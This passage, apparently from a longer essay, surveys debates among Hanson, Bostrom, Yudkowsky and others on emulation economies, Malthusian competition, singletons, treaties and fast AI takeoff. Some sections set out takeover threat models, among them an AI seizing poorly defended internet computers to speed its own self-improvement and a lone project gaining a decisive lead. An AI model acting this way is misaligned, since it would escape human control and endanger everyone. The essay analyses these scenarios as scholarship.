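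The economist Anton Korinek rejects the idea that an economy needs humans to provide demand. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek 2018) describes a range of possible outcomes. At one end, machines receive just enough to keep running and humans receive everything else, as might happen if humans own all the machines. At the other end, machines produce solely for machines and the economy still functions well. This case differs from the fish-and-coconut example mainly in who has the money. In the example, it goes to owners, who stop buying once they have enough, whereas here it goes to machines, which keep buying the parts and power they need.

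Alexander's simplest closed economy has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. If a robot produces 12 tonnes of steel before it wears out and a new one takes 10 tonnes to build, a hundred robots produce enough steel for 120, so the economy can grow by 20 percent per generation of robots without a single consumer. Whoever controls the extra 200 tonnes has the purchasing power. If human shareholders take all of it as dividends, the number of robots stays at a hundred. If they take half, the number grows by 10 percent per generation, and if they take nothing, by 20 percent. After a hundred generations, an economy that paid out nothing would be about 6,000 times as large as one that paid out half.

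A little experimental evidence suggests that AI agents can create demand for one another's output. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports on agents that had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without explicit economic instructions, they produced things of value, exchanged resources and negotiated over opportunities. The experiment does not show that such an economy could sustain itself, because the researchers supplied the environment and the agents may have learned to trade from human writing.

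Alexander doubted that a closed loop would form except by accident. The first companies have to sell to humans, the next ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. But he thought accidents were possible. Two pricing algorithms had once raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. And if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from any human customer, and each layer slightly misread what the next one wanted, the mine might end up doing something no customer could use.

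He also suggested that humans would always be the "stockholders of last resort", because a human must have invested in the first company, but he was unsure of this. If humans keep the purchasing power, the outcome could be wasteful without being a catastrophe. His example was an economy so large compared with its few billion consumers that it sold them glacier water from Pluto.

A company might also have no owner. Alexander imagined a ride-hailing app that took payment in bitcoin and paid anyone who lent it computing power. It might send a little profit to its programmer, but if the programmer died without heirs, the app could keep earning and spending money that belonged to nobody.

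More often, companies might own each other. For example, two automated companies might each own 90 percent of the other, while humans own the remaining 10 percent of both. If the first pays a dividend of $100, humans get $10 and the second company gets $90. When the second company pays that out, humans get another $9. If the companies keep paying out what they receive, humans eventually get the whole $100. So on paper, Alexander was right that humans own everything, even with a 10 percent stake. But each company holds 90 percent of the votes in the other, so unless company law prevents it, the two can vote never to pay a dividend.

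## Was the crowded, competitive future a catastrophe at all?

Two companies that own each other and never pay a dividend benefit nobody, and few people would call a future of such companies good. The emulation economy is harder to judge, because it would be full of minds that might be glad to exist. Hanson, who worked it out in more detail than anyone else, did not think it was a disaster.

In his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson argued that poverty would eventually return unless strong central control held fertility down. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so growth must slow and population would catch up with it. Hanson expected our distant descendants to be "basically happy" despite living near subsistence. Like our foraging ancestors, they would be poor, their world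 would be fragmented and slow to change, and their behaviour would suit it. He thought our own era was the strange one, because we are rich enough to survive our mistakes and so can act on wildly false beliefs and on values that do nothing for our survival or reproduction. He imagined descendants telling tragedies about people of our time who foresaw the long, stable ages ahead, were horrified, and failed to prevent them.

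Hanson called both the false beliefs and the non-adaptive values "delusions", but only the beliefs can be mistaken. Someone who pays for a useless medicine is wrong about what it does, but preferring an evening with friends to earning enough to pay for another copy involves no error, even though selection might remove that preference too. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written shortly before the essay's fifteenth anniversary, Hanson admitted that he had not thought much about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

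### Poverty and servitude

Hanson gave his main reason for optimism in comments under *Superintelligence 18* in January 2015. Most people who ever lived were poor, but he denied that the poor had usually lived like slaves. Most of them were not even employees. If their lives were worth living, an emulation with an equally small income but no hunger, cold or sickness should have a better life than most of our ancestors did. A critic has to say either that most of human history was a misfortune or that a peasant had something an emulation would lack, perhaps children to bring up.

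The evidence about how poor people see their lives is mixed. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses surveys to show that people in poverty do not share some outsiders' romantic view of it. That does not refute Hanson, because a person can hate being poor and still be glad to be alive. A bigger difficulty is his own prediction, in a 1994 essay, that evolution would produce uploads that value life "even when life is hard or short", since minds that refused to be copied at low wages would leave fewer copies. Nearly everyone in such an economy would therefore call life worth living, whether or not it was. Hanson could reply that evolution also gave us our attachment to life, and we trust it, although nobody chose our ancestors for their willingness to live on the lowest wage.

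Another participant hoped that automation would bring abundance for all. Hanson answered that this would require strong limits on population growth, which would mean abundance for people who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not exist yet. Many people would reject that description, because a copy that is never made cannot be deprived of anything.

Bostrom doubted that the difference between a poor worker and a slave would matter much. In *Superintelligence* he pointed out that a free worker on a subsistence wage has nothing left after paying for necessities, and that an owner would pay for a slave's necessities anyway. If regulation pushed wages above subsistence, investors could copy the most compliant workers. They might produce workers who chose to give their surplus back to the employer, despite having full legal rights.

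Hanson called this last idea fanciful because, with wages near subsistence, there would be little to give back and employers would have no reason to bother. The economy would need only people willing to have copies made at low wages. A participant replied that if the alternative was starvation, some emulations would also agree to extensive experiments on their minds, in return for little more than a promise that nobody would leave them in abject pain.

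Bostrom's comparison covers only what a worker can buy. It leaves out a free worker's ability to refuse an order, change employers or go to court, which a slave with the same income lacks. These rights would be worth a lot to the first emulations, who would have ordinary human characters, but less to copies of the most compliant worker available, who might never use them.

Caplan expected emulations to be literal slaves. *Caplan Debate Status* quotes him as saying that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not treat them as human, and that their creators would control which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Hanson answered that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or die against their will. This makes slavery less likely at the start, but it does not protect copies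 that are stolen. Hanson had described that danger in 1994, when he wrote that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might secretly run millions more and use torture to make them work.

### A life of one working day

Digital workers might also die very often. An emulation that needs eight hours of sleep a day spends a third of its running time resting. Bostrom suggested that an employer could avoid this by erasing the tired emulation in the evening and starting a rested copy from a stored file. The new copy would remember nothing of the previous day, so this method wouldn't work for writing a book. But a trained customer service agent might need to remember new information for only twenty minutes. A few emulations would run for years with coaches and evaluators, and employers would use the best as templates for millions of copies a day.

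A typical copy would remember graduating at the top of its class, taking a holiday, sleeping well and hearing a rousing speech. It would be eager to start work. It would die that evening, but this would not trouble it much, because employers would not have picked a template that worried about dying.

How bad this is depends partly on what counts as a person. If every copy is a separate person, the employer ends millions of lives a day. If the whole family of nearly identical copies is one person, that person loses one day's memories with each deletion, which is more like a blackout than a death.

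Whether this future would be a catastrophe also depends on how its workers would feel. Bostrom's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), a blog's reprint of a passage from *Superintelligence*, warns against imagining how we would feel in their place. Owners could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose the mood that made it most productive. How the workers felt would therefore depend on which mood that was.

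People in worldwide surveys rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. Moderate happiness may therefore be useful, but what was useful to hunter-gatherers may not be useful to modified emulations. Bostrom also suggested that cheerfulness may have evolved to impress other people by signaling health and good standing. Without that benefit, a sullen or anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes might be more productive in most jobs. He pictured someone running uphill on a treadmill with no break until death, more than 49 years away. But if joyful eagerness turned out to be the most productive mood, the emulation economy "could be quite paradisiacal". He claimed only that we do not know which outcome to expect.

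Bostrom therefore wanted somebody to be able to intervene if things went badly, and wanted minds to be able to choose death if their lives became worse than not existing. That option would fill a gap in Hanson's story of the contract lawyer. She agrees to a copy if she expects it to find its life worth living, but she may be wrong, and the copy has to live that life. If she was wrong, the copy could choose to die, provided that employers had not selected minds that would never do so.

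### What good would survive?

Bostrom added in a footnote that the outcome might not be morally acceptable even if the workers were always content. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about a version of this problem in December 2008.

In *Two Visions of Heritage*, Hanson wrote that our inheritance consists mostly of innovations that have built up in cells, minds and economies, and that our main task is to avoid disasters and add more innovations. On this view, "impersonal competitive forces" set the abilities, beliefs and values of small individuals. He contrasted this with what he took to be Yudkowsky's view, a heroic saga in which a team of geniuses builds a mind that takes over the world. That mind could discard almost everything the past had produced and would forever love whatever the team had told it to love, so the team's wisdom would determine whether the universe became good or horrible.

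Yudkowsky said that this did not represent his views "even poorly", and turned to Hanson's. Hanson expected values to keep changing and did not seem upset about it. Yudkowsky asked whether there was any change Hanson would refuse to accept. He argued that if hardly any future agents share your values, you would naively expect the future to contain very little that you value. He therefore asked what good thing Hanson expected to come about even if almost nobody valued it in itself. If the answer was "nothing", Yudkowsky wrote, Hanson had described "a universe empty of value", and we should take almost any risk to prevent it.

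In a short published answer, Hanson offered to correct any errors in the views he had attributed to Yudkowsky, and explained that he had been following Yudkowsky's suggestion to look deeper for the core of their disagreement. He said his vision was of the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of a future change in values, he suggested that emulations might be only mildly upset at death when many other recent copies of them were still alive. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not seem terrible to him. The answer otherwise contained only a remark about property.

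He had named a change he could accept, but not one he would reject, or any good that he expected to survive. Predicting a future doesn't mean wanting it, but Yudkowsky had asked whether that future would be good.

Hanson could have given a better answer by pointing out that some people mainly want others to have lives they are glad of. A world of contented strangers would satisfy such a person even if none of the strangers cared about anyone else's happiness, just as a grandmother can be pleased that her grandchildren are happy when they think only about themselves. Yudkowsky's inference fails for this kind of value but holds for many others. If the grandmother also cares about honesty or music, her grandchildren's happiness will not fully make up for their being dishonest or unmusical.

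Hanson came closer to a full defence in a later passage that Grace quoted in her reading group. Parents considering disowning a child, he wrote, should first study the child's life and ask whether the value at stake is a core one. Patriotism, for example, might be only an opinion they picked up in support of something deeper. Foragers often despised the ways of neighbouring farmers, and farmers despised those of industry. Hanson asked readers to look at the emulation era as its typical residents would, see what they enjoyed and took pride in, and listen to their criticisms of us. If readers still wanted to disown these descendants, he could not confidently tell them they were wrong.

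This is good advice, but the history does not show that the descendants will deserve our approval. One participant pointed out that we judge past changes by the values of the side that won. We approve of farming partly because we come from farmers, and the descendants of tireless accountants would presumably approve of their ancestors' way of life too.

### A conflict between generations

Hanson extended the comparison with parents to AI in general. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, had warned that an AI might destroy what humans value, as a side effect of its other activities, unless its designers specifically programmed it to preserve those things. In a short reply, later reprinted online as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, Hanson quoted their warning with "descendants" in place of "machines" and "AI". He said the concern hardly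 depended on whether the descendants were artificial or even intelligent.

Hanson reasoned that our capacities have grown at an accelerating rate, and that values have changed faster whenever capacities did. As change speeds up, people see more of it in one lifetime, so the old have more reason to dislike the values of younger and more powerful generations. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to go much further. They wanted to build descendants with a clearly specified goal, and to slow progress until somebody knew how. Hanson called this "value totalitarianism", by analogy with rulers who sacrifice economic growth to keep political control. He doubted that it was feasible and was wary of the power it would require, but he admitted that it belonged among the possible responses.

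The person who reprinted the reply objected that calling something a descendant does not make it one in the ways that matter. People could call a computer virus their child without owing it the freedom to develop its own values. Designers also have to choose some values. If instilling friendly values counts as brainwashing, so does instilling unfriendly ones, and designers who leave the values to chance are still responsible for them. A commenter added that human generations have rarely had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their parents.

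Another commenter thought Hanson's criticism would make sense against someone who wanted to control emulations tightly, because emulations start with human values and nobody has to load any into them. That seems right, so his criticism is stronger against the fear of a crowded emulation economy than against the fear Muehlhauser and Salamon had. It still does not settle what to think if competition later changes the emulations' values beyond recognition.

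In Econlib's *Robin's answers to my three questions* (2016), Caplan published the rough scores Hanson gave to several futures, from 0 for the worst case to 10 for the best. Hanson gave a 2 to humanity continuing without any AI until it naturally died out, and a 5 to reaching the emulation era with a decent chance of continuing further. If biological humans went extinct a year after that, the score fell only to 4.9. By these scores, an emulation era that was certain to end biological humanity would still be much better than never having AI.

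Caplan was horrified, because he thought human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened and that even an infinite population of emulations would not mitigate it. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is an enormous harm if the future is enormously valuable, and that Caplan's horror made sense only to people who thought consciousness or moral value required a particular kind of atom. Hanson's first point is correct, but his second goes too far. Someone can think emulations matter as much as humans and still regard the deaths of billions of people as a terrible wrong that later happiness does not make up for. Caplan's claim that no number of emulations could make any difference is much harder to defend, unless emulations feel nothing.

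### Many barely good lives or a few excellent ones

The choice of ethical view can change the verdict even if everybody agrees on the facts. Suppose an economy has $1 million a year to support minds, and each mind costs $1,000 a year to run. Let the welfare of one mind be

w = b + ln(income / $1,000)

The logarithm means each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. The number b is the welfare of a life at bare subsistence. If b is zero, such a life is neither better nor worse than not existing. b is positive if work feels like joyful eagerness and negative if it feels like Bostrom's treadmill.

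In a comment under a review titled *The Age of Em* (2016), someone who appears to be Hanson guessed that a typical emulation would be about 10 percent above subsistence. At $1,100 each, the economy supports 909 minds. It could instead support ten minds at $100,000 each, or 368 at about $2,718. Total welfare comes out as follows:

| Welfare at subsistence (b) | 909 minds at $1,100 | 368 minds at $2,718 | 10 minds at $100,000 |
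|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −368 | 184 | 41 |
| 0 | 87 | 368 | 46 |
| 1 | 996 | 736 | 56 |

Someone who cares about average welfare prefers the ten rich minds in every row. If b is zero, their average is 4.6 and the crowd's is about 0.1. Oddly, this view also implies that adding the crowd to the ten rich minds makes the world worse, even if nobody loses anything. If newly discovered resources supported the 909 minds while the ten rich ones kept everything they had, the average would fall from 4.6 to 0.14, although the 909 minds would be glad to exist.

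Someone who cares about total welfare prefers the crowd to the ten rich minds when b is zero or higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the general preference for a huge population with lives barely worth living the Repugnant Conclusion. Here, the ten rich minds come out ahead if b is below about −0.05, so a slight change in how the work feels would reverse the preference.

Even on the total view, the crowded future is not always the best use of the money. If N minds share it equally, total welfare is N × (b + ln(1,000 / N)), which is highest when each mind has a welfare of exactly 1. If b is zero, the best number is 368 minds. Competition pushes the number past this point, because another copy can still cover its costs, until most of the possible welfare is lost. Crowding down to subsistence is best only if b is at least 1, which means that a life at bare subsistence is already very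 good.

This calculation leaves out how long each civilisation lasts. Hanson thought an emulation era would be far better able to avoid extinction. If it lasted a hundred times as long, its total welfare could be larger even with the money badly divided. The calculation also counts only welfare. Someone who wants music, friendship and parenthood to survive would care how the minds spend their time, and would be as disappointed by ten rich minds without those things as by 909 happy workers without them.

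The Mindless Outsourcers scenario is a catastrophe on nearly every view. If nobody is conscious, total welfare is zero, there is nobody to average over, and nobody listens to music. Hanson's advice to see the future as its residents see it does not help if none of them are conscious. The main exception is the view that agents without consciousness can have welfare.

People disagree about whether the All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario would be a catastrophe. It is a clear loss to anyone who values play or friendship for its own sake, and Bostrom counted it as a loss even if the people who kept those things survived as a shrinking minority. For someone who cares only about how minds feel, whether it is a loss depends on which mood makes those minds productive.

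The Malthusian condition on its own is the most disputed case, because poverty does not determine how minds feel or what they care about. Whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much better the future could have been. If b is zero, the crowd's total welfare is 87 out of a possible 368, so more than three quarters of the potential is lost, even though everyone is glad to be alive. If b is 1, the total is 996 out of a possible 1,000, so almost none is lost.

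## Could anything short of a singleton prevent these outcomes?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considered two ways people could prevent a crowded or mindless economy from wasting most of the future's potential. They could stop non-eudaemonic agents from arising, or change what society rewards so that eudaemonic agents do well. He rejected the first and concluded that only a singleton could sustain the second.

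Because uploads change as they learn, a society determined to stop every such agent from arising might have to ban all kinds of experiments and reforms. Bostrom thought such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, because workaholics who would gladly copy themselves are already alive, and he saw no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He kept prevention as a supplement, for example through laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

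Laws and customs already help determine who prospers, so changing the rewards is less radical than it may sound. Bostrom thought a ban on outsourcing would be crude and expensive because it would apply even where outsourcing was most useful. He preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. In the earlier example, a whole mind cost $1,000 a year for a job that a set of rented modules did for $700. If each kind of worker does half the jobs, a tax of $150 on every set of modules pays for a subsidy of $150 to every whole mind, and both then cost an employer $850. Firms would still outsource any job for which modules were more than $300 cheaper before the tax and subsidy.

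### Why not leave it to the market?

An economist might call the subsidy unnecessary because people who value friendship and play can spend their own money on them, and nobody thinks governments have to tax investment to make people consume enough. Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that private spending would work.

One problem is that property rights may fail, through robbery or through laws that favour the eudaemonic agents' competitors. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but because they are less productive, he expected them to lose more than they gained. Even perfectly enforced property rights would not cover stars that nobody owned yet, and the more efficient colonists would reach those first.

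Values may also drift. Suppose that in each generation 1 percent of eudaemonic agents lose interest in everything but work, and nobody changes in the other direction. After a hundred generations, 37 percent of the agents are still eudaemonic, and after five hundred, fewer than 1 percent are. As a partial remedy, Bostrom suggested "safety pacts", in which an upload that is about to modify itself gives a trusted copy the power to reverse the change.

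His third reason is the free-rider problem. Many people might want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each benefits whether or not they pay. Suppose a million people would each give $1,000 to guarantee this, and a conservation fund of $100 million would be enough. If everyone paid $100, everyone would be $900 better off. But one person's $100 is a millionth of the fund. If it improves the chance of success by a millionth, it is worth a tenth of a cent to the giver, so nobody gives.

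An ordinary government could deal with much of this by running the courts, collecting the $100 and enforcing safety pacts. The three market failures are therefore reasons to want a government, and Bostrom needed a further argument to show that a national government would not be enough.

### A country that holds itself back

A country with the tax and subsidy described above spends an average of $850 on each job. A rival that outsources everything spends $700, so it gets 21 percent more done for the same money. A tariff could keep the rival's modules out of the first country's market, but it would not stop the rival from growing faster. Bostrom argued that selection would "simply reemerge at a higher level", among states. Countries that protected eudaemonic life would become marginal or disappear unless they gave up the policy. A singleton could survive being inefficient because it has no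 outside competitors.

He did discuss one way eudaemonic agents might survive without a singleton. If property rights collapsed and everybody fought over resources, eudaemonic agents and other agents could belong to the same alliance, so the less efficient kind would not necessarily die out, even though an ecologist might expect it to. Future agents might also be able to prove, perhaps by letting others scan their minds, that they were permanently committed to one side. Rival coalitions would then bid for the support of agents who had not yet joined. Some eudaemonic agents could negotiate a promise of protection with the coalition that went on to win, and its members could never go back on the deal.

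Bostrom called this "a costly and risky detour". It depends on nobody using a weapon capable of killing everyone, which he admitted was a large assumption. An alliance that has defeated its rivals and enforces basic laws among its members is also itself a kind of singleton. It would probably need the same taxes and subsidies, because competition among its members could otherwise overturn the agreement.

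In this story, the victory matters more than the permanent promises, because two such alliances that shared a border would still have to match each other's growth.

### Fishers, treaties and treaty bots

Assadi does not assume that the answer has to be a single power. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is about "evolutionary futures", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. It names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage. If competition is unavoidable without at least one of them, then

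P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives each condition an even chance must accept at least a 12.5 percent chance of an evolutionary future. Getting that lower bound under 1 percent would take about 79 percent confidence in each condition. These figures are not probabilities of catastrophe, because a future that nobody chose could still be good.

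Assadi's main example of coordination without a ruler comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered places. Each licensed fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved one place along every day. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also coordinated globally, agreeing to limit the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

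Both cases were easier than an agreement about digital minds would be. A country that kept using CFCs did damage roughly in proportion to its use, while one that allowed unlimited copying of digital minds would grow faster than the countries that had signed, so even a very small holdout could eventually outweigh them.

A treaty also has to bind its members after their circumstances change. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by dividing the disputed resources 60 to 40, but nothing would stop the first country from using its larger share to demand more. One proposal is for countries to put large sums in escrow, which they would lose if they broke the agreement. But if a country's economy doubled every month, a deposit worth a tenth of its yearly output would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of its yearly output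 ten months later, unless the deposit grew as fast as the economy.

Rivals might instead build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement on both sides. Each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the design. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how hard this could be. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked sound to expert readers but could give false results. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons that had never existed.

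Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a more ambitious version. Two countries would keep separate governments, but one of the goals of all their military and police AIs would be to uphold the treaty. The countries could store copies of the original enforcement system in several places and reload one to check whether its successors had drifted. This would require far better methods of reading an AI's goals from its internal workings than existed when the essay appeared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a political problem with verification, asking whether states would accept as much monitoring as an AI agreement needs, even if the monitoring worked.

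### Is a treaty a singleton?

Assadi treats world government and multilateral coordination as separate conditions but accepts that the boundary may be fuzzy. For example, the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, could have counted as either one state or several. Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers both sides of this boundary, and his examples include a stable alliance of leading powers. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom added that all advanced cultures would also form a singleton if they came to hold the same basic values. He wrote that the essential property of all singletons is that they can solve global coordination problems.

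Preventing harmful competition is a global coordination problem. If anything that can solve such problems counts as a singleton, then his conclusion that only a singleton can prevent harmful competition is true by definition, and it gives no reason to prefer a world government to a treaty.

Bostrom's formal definition is stricter, because it also requires unchallengeable power and control over taxes and territory. Suppose every country agreed to tax outsourcing at the same rate and to require every new copy of a mind to start with some capital, but each kept its own army, set its other taxes and could leave with a year's notice. The agreement would coordinate the whole world while it lasted, but it would not be a singleton under the strict definition, because it could not stop a powerful member from leaving. If it worked, Bostrom's conclusion would be false.

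He would presumably answer that it could not work for long, because a member could gain by leaving in any year, and over a million years one of them surely would. That seems right, and it means his conclusion is about permanent control. Only an arrangement that nobody can leave or defeat could control evolution forever. But a temporary agreement could still be very valuable if it lasted until the competition ended for some other reason, such as there being no more unclaimed galaxies within reach.

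The treaty that Forethought describes would probably be a singleton even on the strict definition, provided that every country joined, no army would obey an order to break it, and it covered taxes and territory. There would still be no world government. So Bostrom's argument, at its most convincing, supports a binding agreement more than a single ruler. He said himself that a singleton could be a minimal structure that hardly disturbed people's lives.

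### Could people simply defend what they have?

Assadi's remaining condition, that defence is much easier than attack, needs no agreement. A community could then ignore its competitors and live as it likes. The Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean, may be an example. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the continents but could not displace the Andamanese until they had ships that could reach the islands. This condition is an exception to Bostrom's claim, because a world of well-defended communities that never coordinated would not be a singleton even on his broad definition.

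Defensive advantages have been temporary so far. Forethought notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found an answer. The balance could become permanent if defence was still easier once everything had been invented. Star systems might then stay with their first owners indefinitely. But Forethought also warned, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that a swarm of drones is now much cheaper to build and operate than to defend against. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is wary of confident predictions either way. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), he says people often tell him they are sure that war in space will favour the defender.

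Even a perfect defence protects only what a community already holds. If its faster neighbours took every unclaimed star, a eudaemonic community could be safe for billions of years and still end up with a tiny share of the universe, which Bostrom counted as a disaster. To prevent that, the communities would have to coordinate by agreeing on how to divide the stars before the race began.

### Rivals who like the race

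Proposals from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern a race between states to build superintelligent AI, and not all of them apply to slow competition. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models that race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it believes others will. If this is right, better monitoring could be enough, because a state that could see the others holding back would not want to race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more pessimistic and expects states to break treaties not backed by a threat of force. It proposes that rival powers deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them. That might prevent a takeover, but economic competition would continue, and the strategy includes measures to keep each state competitive.

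Carlsmith explains why slow competition may be harder to stop than an arms race. In some races, everybody loses and would rather slow down. Two civilisations that burn whole galaxies to travel slightly faster could both gain by agreeing to stop, even if one of them only wants to make paperclips, because it could turn the material it saves into paperclips. But a "locust", which wants only to expand, like Shulman's Locusts, has no reason to agree. It would burn a galaxy to travel 1 percent faster and consider nothing wasted.

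The others would have to stop locusts from coming into existence or from becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of this, and finds it frightening. It could mean limiting reproduction, economic growth, new technology and the settlement of space. He compares whoever enforced these limits to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. Competition could also gradually lead ordinary agents to value growth for its own sake, so the enforcers might have to watch everyone, including themselves.

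This brings back much of Bostrom's argument. A treaty among willing members is enough if every party dislikes the race, but otherwise the members need power over those who never signed. Even a singleton on Earth might not be enough if it later met alien locusts, though Carlsmith guesses that no aliens are close enough for this to matter.

### Could competition police itself?

Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, doubts that competition needs a controller. Human kindness and anger at cheats evolved under harsh competition, because cooperative groups defeat uncooperative individuals. And when one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it, much as weaker states unite against a strong one.

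Beren thinks cooperation depends on agents having roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, and repeated dealings in which they remember who cheated. The agents also can't be too clever. People follow rules like "do not steal" partly because working out exactly when stealing would benefit them takes too much thought. AIs might be able to work it out every time. They might also merge instead of trading, or become so unequal that the strongest had no need to cooperate.

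The argument gives some reason to expect honesty and cooperation among many similar AIs. It is weaker as a reply to Bostrom, who agreed that evolution had produced love and play but asked whether it would keep them. AIs could be honest and cooperate with one another without having either.

### A cure that could be worse

Bostrom ended *The Future of Human Evolution* by warning that even if only a singleton could prevent the catastrophe, what people should promote now is a separate question, because a singleton might become a permanent, oppressive global regime. In *What is a Singleton?* he described limits on the damage a bad state can do today. Other states can overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, and better societies elsewhere can inspire reform, but a bad singleton would face none of these limits. Assadi quotes Caplan, who adds that a world dictatorship could safely stagnate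 because it would have nobody to fall behind. It might even become more stable, since the rule "avoid all change" is easy to follow.

A regime would not need permanent control at the start. Forethought imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their position for only ten years. They use those years to find ways to hold power for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. Later they might design the minds of new citizens so that nobody would want to rebel.

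*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that a singleton "might be worse than the disease". *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly objects to relying on one well-intentioned AI because nothing else could correct it if its goals were slightly wrong. The paper accepts that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing, and looks to reputation systems and other institutions that help separate agents cooperate. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* likewise treats both domination by one actor and erosion through competition as dangers.

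Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government. A treaty that its members can leave is less likely to become a tyranny, but it is also less likely to last. Treaties enforced by AI would last longer, but Forethought warns that they could persist even if both sides came to regret them. A clause allowing cancellation by unanimous consent would solve that problem, though it would not help a country that was the only one to regret the treaty.

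## Why did many of these writers expect a single winner?

Several of these writers doubted that there would be two or more powers to sign a treaty for long. Yudkowsky expected the first AI that could improve itself to outpace all its rivals. Shulman and Bostrom also described how a world of many competing digital minds might later merge into a single power. An early takeover would prevent the slow scenarios, while a late merger might come only after competition had eroded much of what people value.

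### An AI that improves itself

In a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) thought sharp jumps in machine intelligence were likely, although he declined to give narrow confidence intervals. He thought a superintelligence might soon develop molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build machines atom by atom, and that the future would then depend mainly on the goals of the first such AI. He wanted a strategy that would leave people no worse off if the jump never came. But he worried much more about plans made for slow-growing AI, because those plans would fail catastrophically if one AI jumped ahead.

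In posts from late 2008, Yudkowsky explained why a jump might happen. Someone who spends the interest on a bond receives the same amount every year, while someone who reinvests it gets compound growth. Technology already compounds, because each discovery helps with the next, but the human brains that make the discoveries stay the same. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would also improve the mind making the discoveries. Yudkowsky expected this process either to peter out quickly or to explode, because a smooth and moderate rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

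In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the first nuclear reactor to show how much can depend on a small difference in returns. In Chicago in 1942, each neutron in Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the output doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because uranium releases a few of its neutrons after a delay. If each neutron had led to an average of 1.0006 immediate neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI.

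An AI might cross a similar threshold without a clever idea. The post *Hard Takeoff* describes one running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then rents much more computing power, or takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five. Later improvements to its code also run on all the new hardware, so each one speeds up the work more than it would have before.

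Hanson found this mathematics unpersuasive. In a real economy, dozens of things speed each other up, yet growth is usually steady and exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He said that anyone who picks two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can get a formula that goes to infinity.

### How long would one project stay ahead?

Rapid growth produces a single winner only if the leader finishes before its rivals catch up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the usual lead of one technology project over the next. In past races, such as those to build nuclear weapons and launch satellites, that lead had been months or years. He thought it highly unlikely that two projects would be close enough to go through a fast takeoff together. He thought several projects probably would in a slow takeoff, and that either outcome was possible in a moderate one.

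He added that a takeoff that accelerates can turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Suppose a project needs a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, and starts six months ahead of its nearest rival. Progress is slow for the first nine months, then fast for the last three, once the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everybody else does. The leader finishes in month twelve, three months before its rival reaches the fast phase.

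Yudkowsky had made a more extreme version of this argument in the 2008 post *Total Nano Domination*. He imagined a race to emulate human brains in which the winner led by a single day. If its emulations ran ten thousand times faster than people, one hour would give them more than a year to repair themselves and increase their speed. If they then reached a hundred thousand times human speed, the next hour would give them another eleven years. He did not expect this particular future, and he accepted that the lead would bring no special advantage if slow computers limited the first emulations to a hundredth of human speed.

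Hanson accepted much the same condition. If scientists learned to scan and model brains long before computers were cheap enough, emulations would displace human workers gradually as computer costs fell. But if the breakthrough in modelling came last, when computers were already cheap, the group that made it could gain enormous wealth. So part of the dispute over emulations depended on which technology would be ready last, which nobody knew.

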